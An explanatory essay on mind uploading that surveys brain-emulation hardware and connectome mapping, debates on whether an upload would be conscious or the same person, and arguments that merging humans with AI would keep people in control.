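Nobody knows how finely a model has to copy a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list possible levels of detail, from coarse models of brain regions down to individual molecules. More detailed models require less understanding of what the brain is doing, because the modeller copies simple parts and lets their interactions produce the rest, but they have enormously more parts and so need more computing power. Experts at a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held tended to expect that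 a network of spiking neurons would be enough, perhaps with the electrical state of the membranes and the concentrations of some chemicals added.

The roadmap also estimated when computers would be powerful enough to emulate a human brain if Moore's law continued: 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for a model that included each cell's detailed electrical behaviour, and 2044 for one that also included each cell's metabolism. These estimates cover only hardware, and in 2019 there was no map of a human brain for such a computer to run.

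Hardware has roughly reached the level that the lowest of these estimates assumed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of one mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives a rough figure of 26 to 344 quadrillion operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Supercomputers can already perform that many operations. Memory is a tighter limit because a leading AI chip of 2025 held only 288 gigabytes. Storing the model alone would take 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, which would have to exchange signals constantly. These requirements would rise steeply if the model also had to include metabolism or individual proteins.

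Lu and colleagues have simulated a network of this size, with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. But they took the wiring from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average, and a computer filled in the connections statistically. The model therefore doesn't contain any person's memories. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

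### The maps that exist

The best-known map of a whole adult brain comes from one female fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The project, FlyWire, started with electron microscope images that another group had released. Software traced the neurons, and fly laboratories, paid proofreaders and volunteers spent about 33 person-years correcting the errors. To check the quality, the team proofread 826 neurons again, and the original versions scored 99.2 percent by volume against the new ones.

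The map still has gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but only 44.7 percent of their receiving ends were attached to a proofread neuron, because most of the rest are on thin branches that nobody had reconnected to their neurons. The images were too coarse to show electrical synapses, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. A program also had to predict which chemical each neuron releases. These gaps have a limited effect on the map as a whole, since important connections usually consist of many synapses and the team counted a connection only if it had at least five.

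Differences between flies matter more for uploading. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier partial map and found that strong connections were largely stable, but that the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, a region that flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire brain as in the earlier map. Biologists who study flies in general can average over such differences, but copying a particular fly or person requires getting them right.

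The most informative map of a mammal's brain covers about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain. The MICrONS consortium, which published its results in 2025, first recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, in fourteen sessions over six days, and then sliced and imaged the same tissue. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. Modellers need both activity and wiring from the same animal to learn how structure relates to function. The tracing is far from finished, however. By January 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had proofread just over 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

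Surgeons treating epilepsy removed a human sample of similar size, which is less than a millionth of a brain and contains about 16,000 cells. The first data release included 104 cells that people had fully proofread.

Some of the most accurate models of the mouse brain use no wiring map. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex, and it learned to predict how neurons would respond to films it had not seen. The network's predictions are useful for studying vision, but it doesn't necessarily compute them the way the brain does, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

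### Why nobody has fully emulated the worm

Sceptics of uploading often point to *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing it by hand, and forty years later nobody has an emulation that does everything the worm does. The volunteer project OpenWorm, which started in 2011, produced a virtual worm capable of basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons in detail, along with a body, and moves toward food in a realistic zigzag. It does not learn, and its makers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity looked right, because nobody had measured most of them.

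The wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines behaviour. It records that two neurons connect but not how strongly one drives the other. It also misses signals that bypass the synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread through tissue and change how distant neurons respond. In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters by activating neurons one at a time with light and watching the others, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that would not have been predicted from the wiring. As of the 2025 report, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

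A further problem is that a snapshot does not show the rule by which a worm's synapses or chemistry change with experience, as they must when the worm learns to associate a smell with food.

Modellers also can't simply adjust the unknown values until the virtual worm behaves properly, because many different combinations of synaptic strengths can produce the same crawling. A model with the wrong strengths may match the animal in one test and fail in the next. To rule out the wrong combinations, researchers need to disturb the real nervous system in many ways and compare its responses with the model's. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to do this for every neuron in the worm, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

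The worm's record is weaker evidence against uploading than it seems. Many of its neurons use graded voltages where ours fire spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses, so in some respects it is harder to emulate than its size suggests. Methods for controlling its neurons with light date only from 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. But human brains also have neuropeptides and unknown learning rules, and no one has shown that a model can leave them out.

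### The virtual fly of 2026

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from an early release of the FlyWire map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes a release with 127,978 neurons, and most of the missing ones were light-sensing cells. Every neuron in the model followed the same simple rule, and the team fitted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they used for the whole brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

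They then used the model to predict the results of experiments on feeding and grooming, such as silencing a particular neuron, and 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, and it suggests that wiring carries most of the information behind some reflexes. We can infer little about memory from it, because the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, and the model includes no learning and almost no chemistry beyond excitation and inhibition.

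In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had connected a brain model of this kind to a virtual body. The model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. A video showed the virtual fly performing several behaviours. The company said in its announcement, carried by Human Progress, that the earlier brain model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. The 2025 report, which Shiu co-authored, gives 91 percent.

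The announcement did not show that the fly's own wiring produced the walking. The Transmitter reports that Eon connected the parts using deep reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that a random network connected to the body in this way might also generate a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. Shiu partly agreed, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model". Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

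A simple control would help show how much the connectome contributes to the walking. Eon could scramble the connections, repeat the training and see whether the fly still walked as well. If it did, the connectome would be contributing little. Until someone runs that test, the 164 earlier predictions are better evidence for the brain model than the video is.

### From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion

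The gap between a fly brain and a human brain is larger than the difference in neuron count alone, because a human brain also has more synapses per neuron and its cells are spread over far more tissue. The figures below combine FlyWire's synapse count with the 2025 report's estimates.

| | Fruit fly | Human | Human ÷ fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 86 billion | about 610,000 |
| Synapses | 130 million | 100 to 1,000 trillion | about 0.8 to 8 million |
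| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ | about 30 million |
| Raw images at 10 nm resolution | 80 terabytes | 2.4 zettabytes | about 30 million |

The images of a single human brain would fill roughly 15 percent of all the digital storage that existed in 2025. Storage is the easier problem, because compression can already shrink such images by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing. That would leave about 19 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could plausibly store.

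Proofreading is much harder. At FlyWire's rate, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years (33 × 610,000). This is an underestimate, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting just the nearby branches of one neuron's axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours. If each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex took as long, the cortex alone would need about 320 million years of full-time work.

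So the project depends on automation, which is improving quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. In 2025 an AI system called PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If that gain held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $80–250 million, about the same as imaging. Even with the same gain, proofreading a human cortex would still take almost four million person-years.

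The overall cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project, at 2025 prices, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about 12 cents per neuron.

More money would not solve the problem of recording a living human brain, because scattered light limits microscopes to the outer millimetre or so of tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Anyone who emulates a person will therefore have to infer how the person's neurons behaved mostly from their structure.

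### Would a preserved brain still hold memories?

That plan works only if memories are stored in structures that survive preservation. There is good evidence that memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. This has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, according to McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) in *Structural brain preservation*. Worms also kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, but nobody has independently replicated the result, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, whose authors include one of the original researchers.

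These cases show that a brain can pause and restart, but not that a scan of a chemically fixed brain would capture everything the restart relied on. When researchers chill slices of hippocampus, dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses form) disappear. They return in the same places when the slices are warmed. Something in the tissue must have preserved their locations, and a map made while the slices were cold might have missed it.

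Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. They invited specialists in memory storage and a much larger group who had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Fewer, 45.6 percent, agreed that someone with enough scientific knowledge could read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, while 32.1 percent disagreed.

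Respondents then estimated what would be possible if aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly. The median estimate was a 41 percent chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's remembered behaviour, the median was 40 percent, and it rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells before preservation.

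The first two medians are oddly close, since recovering one memory should be much easier than recovering nearly all of them. Perhaps many respondents thought that memories would survive together or not at all, or they may never have thought about the question before, in which case their numbers mean little.

Response rates were also low, at 12.1 percent for the memory specialists and 7.3 percent for the conference group. The specialists were more pessimistic about decoding some memories, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent, but so few of them responded that the difference could be chance. One of the survey's three authors works for a foundation that promotes brain preservation, and another has written a book arguing for it. The invitation omitted the topic of the questions, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists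 disagree and that many take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence of which side is right. Real preservation, often hours after death, would also be worse than the ideal case.

Respondents also estimated when somebody would first emulate each of three species. The median dates for a 50 percent chance were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075. People closer to the work tend to be more hopeful. The 2025 report's key findings suggest that faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute, which employs one of the report's authors, describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". If the survey's dates are more accurate, most adults alive in 2026 could hope to be uploaded only from a preserved brain.

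## Whether an uploaded mind would be the same person

Someone who preserves her brain for uploading needs the upload to be conscious and to be her. Even a perfect emulation might feel nothing, or it might have a rich inner life but be a new person who wrongly remembers having been her. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) treats consciousness and identity as separate questions, because answering one does not settle the other.

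### Would the upload be conscious?

Functionalists think an uploaded mind would be conscious because it would keep the brain's causal organisation. Biological theorists disagree because they think only living tissue can have experiences. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) uses a thought experiment that resembles Moravec's gradual replacement. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) Chalmers supposes that a silicon brain with exactly the organisation of a human one has no experience, then tries to show that this has implausible consequences.

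1. Replace a conscious man's neurons with chips, one at a time, until the whole brain is silicon.
2. Each chip does just what the neuron did, so the man's behaviour never changes. He describes what he sees in the same words throughout.
3. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, his experience either vanished at a single step or faded over many.
4. If it vanished at a single step, one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature is that abrupt.
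5. If it faded, there was a stage at which he was still conscious but wrong about nearly everything he experienced. Chalmers calls the man at this stage Joe. At a basketball game Joe raves about the bright red uniforms while experiencing a dull pink.
6. Joe is rational and attentive, and we know of no such person who is so badly mistaken about his own experience. So the experience probably never faded, and the silicon brain is conscious.

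Some blind people with brain damage do insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. To show that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original, he also imagines a surgeon installing a silicon copy of one visual circuit beside the real one, with a switch between them. If the silicon produced blue where the neurons produced red, flipping the switch would make an apple change colour before the patient's eyes without her noticing.

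Chalmers says the argument makes his conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. Its weak point is that it relies on Joe's judgements about his own experience. Somebody who doubts that a fully silicon brain's reports are evidence of experience has no obvious reason to trust the reports of a half-silicon one. Neurons may do something that makes our judgements about our experiences reliable, and the surgery might remove it. The argument also assumes that chips can do a neuron's job. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can support the organisation that consciousness needs.

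John Searle, the best-known opponent of machine minds, imagined a man in a room following a rule book for answering Chinese messages. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. But in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) allowed that somebody might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips, and denied only that running a program is enough to produce thought.

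Searle also answered the replacement story by imagining a patient who is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers objects that her horror would be a new belief, and that a brain whose parts all work as before could not form one. This objection rules out the trapped patient, but Searle could still say that the patient is like Joe and notices nothing.

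According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on physical structure. A system's Φ measures roughly how far the causal power of the whole exceeds that of its parts taken separately. A brain has a high Φ, but a conventional computer has a very low one whatever program it runs, because its hardware breaks down into many small parts that do not form one causal whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes this position as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism. However, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense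 as we are.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected in 2019 that engineers could in principle replace any network containing loops with a loop-free one that behaves identically. The theory counts the network with loops as conscious and the loop-free one as not conscious, so no experiment on behaviour could confirm the theory.

Searle and Tononi could therefore accept that a woman with silicon neurons might be conscious and still deny that a program in a data centre could be. They disagree with Chalmers about whether a running program has the brain's causal organisation or only describes it. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect because of the replacement argument. That argument is more convincing for chips that physically replace neurons than for the conventional computers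 that most emulation researchers expect to use.

The transhumanist David Pearce also denies that digital minds are possible. In an interview with Vinding in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), he bases this view on the "binding problem", the question of how a brain's scattered activity becomes one experience. A person watching football, for example, sees 22 players on one pitch rather than separate edges and colours. Pearce thinks a computer could never do this, because its ones and zeros stay separate. Even if each of them had a tiny experience of its own, he says, a faster or more complex program would not combine those experiences into a mind.

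But Pearce acknowledges that neurons are separate cells too. To explain how brains produce unified experience, he suggests that neurons enter joint quantum states, an idea he calls "crazy" but testable. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain. Without the quantum conjecture, Pearce's argument would count against human consciousness as much as digital consciousness. If he is right, uploading would destroy people without creating conscious replacements, and a future run by digital AIs would have no conscious beings to enjoy it.

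### Would it be you?

Suppose an upload is conscious. Whether it is the same person as the original is a question of numerical identity, which Derek Parfit distinguishes from qualitative identity in *The unimportance of identity*. His example is two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike, and so qualitatively identical, but are not numerically identical because there are two of them. Similarly, an upload could be exactly like someone in every mental respect without being that person. Chalmers makes the point with a perfect twin. If somebody kills me and spares my twin, I am dead, however well the twin remembers my life.

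Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it takes for a person to survive, and three matter most here. On the biological account, a person survives only as long as her organism, or perhaps her brain, does. On the psychological account, she survives if a later person is linked to her by overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. On Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" account, she is whichever later being continues her most closely, provided it is close enough. The table applies each account to four cases and assumes that uploads are conscious.

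| Case | Biological | Psychological | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys the brain | She dies | She survives | She survives |
| A scan leaves the original alive | She is the original | Two people qualify, so the account needs an extra rule | She is the original |
| Chips replace her neurons one by one | She dies, at no exact point | She survives | She survives |
| Engineers edit the upload by 1 percent a year | She died when they uploaded her | She survives if a chain of small steps is enough | It depends whether we compare the result with last year's version or with the first |

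In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson defends the biological view of personal identity, on which a mind uploaded by destructive scan would not be the same person. He argues that we are material things and that a material thing can exchange all its matter over time but not all at once. He concludes that nobody can send a person to a computer by transferring information, just as nobody can send a shoe by telegraph.

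Transhumanists often reply that a person is a pattern. Ray Kurzweil has compared himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks. Olson answers that many things can share a pattern, much as they can share a number or a shape, but a pattern cannot fall asleep, change its mind or think. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. Some supporters of uploading accept a version of this. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes that the particular individual, the "token", is lost, but thinks that saving the "type" may be worth that loss. The transhumanist philosopher Patrick Hopkins gives up the hope of transferring oneself altogether. According to The New Atlantis, he argues that people who expect to do so are treating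 the mind as a separate substance, which contradicts their own materialism.

Olson illustrates the difficulty with an example. A British society wants a replica of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer questions about his work, without troubling the man himself. An Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. Both have a scan of his brain, but neither could do anything different from the other to get what it wants.

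If the original survives the scan, the upload and the woman on the operating table are both psychologically continuous with the patient. They cannot both be her, because they are not identical to each other. Most defenders of the psychological account therefore add that continuity preserves a person only if it does not branch. Olson points out that a painless scan would then kill the patient, even if the woman on the table got up and went home. He would also cease to exist if Martians secretly copied his brain tonight, though nobody would notice.

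The closest continuer account avoids this, because the woman who goes home is closer to the patient than the upload is. But it makes the patient's survival as the upload depend on events elsewhere, such as whether a technician in another room destroyed her brain. If she died an hour after the scan, the upload would become her at that moment, which is hard to believe.

**Gradual replacement.** Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose doctors replace 1 percent of his brain with silicon every month for 100 months. No single month's replacement seems enough to kill Dave, and if he is the same person after each one, he is the same person at the end. An opponent can say that survival comes in degrees and Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be gradually killing us too. A biological theorist can reply that a living cell builds new molecules into itself,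 whereas a chip never becomes part of the organism's life.

Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives replacement over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and it is hard to say why instant replacement would kill him. This turns the case for gradual uploading into a case for destructive scanning. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next, as with a ship whose owner replaces one plank at a time. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

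If engineers change a different 1 percent of an upload every year, none of the original is left after 100 years. If they choose the 1 percent at random each year, some edits alter parts they have already changed. The share of the original left after $n$ years is then $0.99^n$, which is about one half after 69 years and under 1 percent after 459.

When a mind changes in small steps, each version remembers and resembles the one before it almost completely. Parfit distinguished two relations that usually occur together. Connectedness is the direct link between two people, such as remembering what the other did, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is a chain of strong links, which can be unbroken even if the people at its two ends share nothing. Chalmers thinks that a person would reasonably count as surviving if engineers overhauled her mind one component at a time. That is believable when she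 guides the changes herself, as people partly do in growing up. It is much harder to believe if each year's edit replaces another 1 percent of her memories and character with her neighbour's. The steps are just as small, but they end in a copy of the neighbour, who may still be alive, so a chain of small steps cannot be sufficient by itself for her to survive.

### Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters

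Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, thought that some of these questions had no answer and that we did not need one. His argument starts from the fact that people have survived strokes and operations that disabled half of the brain. A woman would presumably also survive if surgeons could move her whole brain into a new body, so she would survive if they moved one half and destroyed the other.

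Suppose the surgeons put each half into a different body and both operations succeed. Two people wake up with her memories and character. She cannot be both, and nothing favours one over the other, so strictly speaking she is neither. Yet if only one operation had succeeded, she would have survived, and her relation to each person is the same as it would have been in that case. It would be absurd to consider the outcome as bad as death just because both operations succeeded.

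Parfit concluded that we should care about "relation R" rather than identity. *What Matters in Survival*, a set of course notes on his work, defines relation R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Parfit himself thought any cause would do, including a scanner. Relation R can hold between one person and two successors, so an upload has this relation to the original person whether the scan is destructive or leaves that person alive. The edited upload's relation to the original weakens each year because connectedness fades.

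This implies that dying is about as good as ordinary survival for someone who knows that a replica will live on, look after her children and finish her book. Parfit accepted this conclusion but admitted that he found it hard to believe.

Olson does not believe that uploading would preserve what matters. He imagines kidnappers who will scan his brain, create a computer person just like him, and then torture one of the two, letting him choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent, but he would much rather the computer person suffered. Most people would probably say the same. A follower of Parfit can answer that our reactions to such cases are a poor guide because we learned to care about our futures in a world where bodies and minds are never separated. Olson grants that he may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

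### Schneider's warning and the branching reply

The American philosopher Susan Schneider thinks transhumanists risk mistaking death for improvement. In *Artificial You* (2019) she discusses Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who is dying and has his mind copied into an android. After the scan he finds he is still in his old body. The android, which has his pattern of memories and thoughts, leaves to live his life, while Jake stays behind to die.

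Schneider concludes that having someone's pattern is not enough to be that person. If a person must also follow a continuous path through space, as ordinary objects do, then destructive uploading also fails to preserve Jake, because his brain never travels to the android. Destroying the original Jake would only hide this failure, because he would no longer be there to show that the android is someone else. Schneider and Joseph Corabi have argued that gradual uploading raises the same problems.

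Her worry extends to people who are never scanned. Even if the pattern view is right, someone who alters their memory, reasoning and personality enough may end the pattern that made them who they were. This danger grows with the size of the change, and transhumanists want radical changes. The resulting being might be delighted and sincerely report that the procedure had worked, so its testimony would not settle the matter. Schneider does not claim to know how much change a person can survive. She recommends caution because the question is open and a mistake would be fatal.

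Michael Cerullo, who defends uploading, replied to such arguments in 2015 with a theory he calls branching identity. He argues that a person's consciousness continues in any conscious being that contains at least half of her psychological structure at the time of the copy. Jake's stream of consciousness would therefore continue in both bodies, and the two branches would become different selves as they had different experiences. On this view, the Jake who wakes in his old body is right that he has not moved, and the android is equally right that it was Jake.

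Cerullo supports this by citing patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. He considers each half a separate conscious self that continues the earlier one. But Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two such patients could respond to objects anywhere in view with either hand, which suggests that their consciousness was still largely unified. Cerullo also imagines a machine that switches a person between neurons and chips every 30 milliseconds. If only the neurons could carry the person's stream of consciousness, one person after another would begin and end in the middle of a thought, with no change in behaviour.

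Cerullo concludes that people who want to live longer should choose destructive uploading, because leaving the original alive creates a branch that will still die. This advice depends on timing, because an original who wakes up for even an hour is, by Cerullo's own account, a separate self, and destroying him would kill someone. William Bauer objected in 2017 that Cerullo's theory interprets branching no better than Parfit's. Parfit can say that both branches have everything that matters without explaining how one person's consciousness becomes two.

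### What philosophers think

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not everyone answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these shares for uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, and for a teletransporter, which rebuilds the body from new matter.

| | Survival | Death | Other | Answers |
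|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.46% | 54.23% | 18.80% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35.24% | 40.06% | 25.52% | 1,575 |

The shares include people who leaned towards an answer, and add up to slightly more than 100 percent because respondents could choose more than one.

The psychological view of identity was nevertheless the most popular, with 43.65 percent, against 19.07 percent for the biological view. Doubts about machine consciousness probably explain part of the mismatch with the answers on uploading. Asked whether any future AI systems will be conscious, 39.19 percent of respondents said yes or leaned that way and 26.83 percent said no. Uploading and teletransportation both rebuild a person from information, but only the teletransporter produces a living brain, and fewer respondents thought it fatal. This comparison is rough because different numbers of people answered the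 two questions.

A majority of philosophers can be wrong, and most of those who answered do not specialise in uploading. But their doubts matter more to a healthy person, who risks decades of life on a disputed theory by accepting a destructive scan, than to someone close to death, who has much less to lose. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines grandchildren asking why our generation refused brain preservation, and concluding that we died because we could not accept that we were physical machines.

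### What Parfit's view implies about future minds

Many people would regard a future full of flourishing minds as a disaster if no one alive today and none of our descendants survived to see it. Part of that reaction is concern for ourselves, which Parfit's view weakens. If he is right, a person's survival consists in links of memory, character and intention that fade over an ordinary life anyway, and there is no deeper fact beyond them. Someone who accepts this has less reason to insist that future minds be continuations of particular people.

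She still has some reason, because relation R matters on Parfit's view, and a newly designed AI with nobody's memories or plans stands in that relation to no one. Some philosophers also accept his account of identity but deny that it changes what we owe each other. A person who wants to go on living has a claim against anyone who would kill her, whether or not her future self is strictly identical to her.

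The view is a bigger problem for transhumanists who would happily become something unrecognisable. A woman who looks forward to the hundredth year of her edited upload is anticipating a mind that shares none of her memories, tastes or aims, and is connected to her only by a chain of small changes. If engineers could build the same mind without starting from her, she would need to explain why that would be so much worse.

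## Merging with AI and whether it would keep humans in control

Many transhumanists hope that people won't have to choose between a future of enhanced humans and a future of machines, because the two could join. In a merger, a human mind and an AI would become parts of one thinking system in which the human continues to exist. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, have also recommended merging as a safety measure. The argument is that the most powerful minds will not leave people behind if people are part of them. But people use "merger" to mean several different things, and the safety argument works better for some than for others.

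### Four kinds of merger

The mildest kind of merging needs no surgery. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that the process had already begun, since our phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. Some philosophers think a tool can literally become part of a mind, though most people would call what Altman describes dependence. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Their conditions included that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts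 what he finds there without checking.

An AI assistant on a phone can meet these conditions for a heavy user. But Otto wrote his notebook himself and it stays as he left it, while an assistant supplies conclusions its user never reached, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. So even if such a tool can be part of the user's mind, as Clark and Chalmers argue, the user may not control it.

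A brain-computer interface physically links the brain to a computer. It reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. In a typical implant, electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons while a paralysed person tries to move or speak. Software learns which firing patterns go with which attempts, and can then turn new attempts into cursor movements or words.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots to travel through the blood vessels into the brain and link the neocortex, the outer sheet that handles language and abstract thought, to artificial neurons in data centres. A person who needed a cleverer idea would draw on these artificial neurons without noticing where the thinking took place. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expected this in the 2030s. His best-known forecasts are from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where, as Fortune (2026) recounts, he predicted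 human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045.

Such forecasts rely heavily on trends in computing. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* plots 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and later every year. Cheaper computing is a reasonable basis for predicting strong AI, and 2029 is no longer an unusual guess for its arrival. The trend is a much weaker basis for predicting when anyone could send robots into the brain's capillaries.

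Finally, an uploaded mind could merge with an AI. Engineers could connect the upload to other software without surgery. This is the most speculative kind of merger, because nobody has uploaded a person, and an upload might not be conscious or be the same person as the original. But it is the only kind in which the human part could run faster than a biological brain.

### The safety argument

According to The Debrief, Altman wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to dominate the planet, and that we should all want "one team" whose members care about one another. He thought people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) or work out what a successful merge looks like. A critical article in The Nation (2026) takes him to mean that merging is our best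 chance of surviving artificial superintelligence.

Musk added a claim about engineering. In 2018 he said that the long-term purpose of Neuralink was to let humans be "symbiotic with AI", and that "we have a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow a way to communicate. Bandwidth is the amount of information that a connection can carry per second. Together, the two men's arguments come to something like this:

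1. AI will surpass human intelligence.
2. Humans who stay separate from it will lose out.
3. What prevents us from joining it is the narrow link between brain and machine.
4. A wider link would keep human will in charge of the combined system.

The first two steps are in Altman's post. The third and fourth are mainly Musk's, and Altman's argument does not depend on them. Altman wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He has since moved closer to Musk's position. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), Altman co-founded the research company Merge Labs in a personal capacity, and the company aims to connect to the brain at "much higher bandwidth".

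AI has already surpassed people at many tasks, so the first step is mostly a question of timing. The second step is less certain. A more capable species threatens a weaker one only if it wants something that harms the weaker one, and Altman's example assumes that both want to dominate. An AI that wanted people to flourish could leave unmerged people better off than they are now. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* gives a reason to merge that doesn't depend on AI being hostile. It says it is hard to imagine how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without further breakthroughs, and predicts that "the accelerated fusion of man and machine" will be one of them. This worry is more believable, because people could lose their grasp on the world even if the AI running it were friendly.

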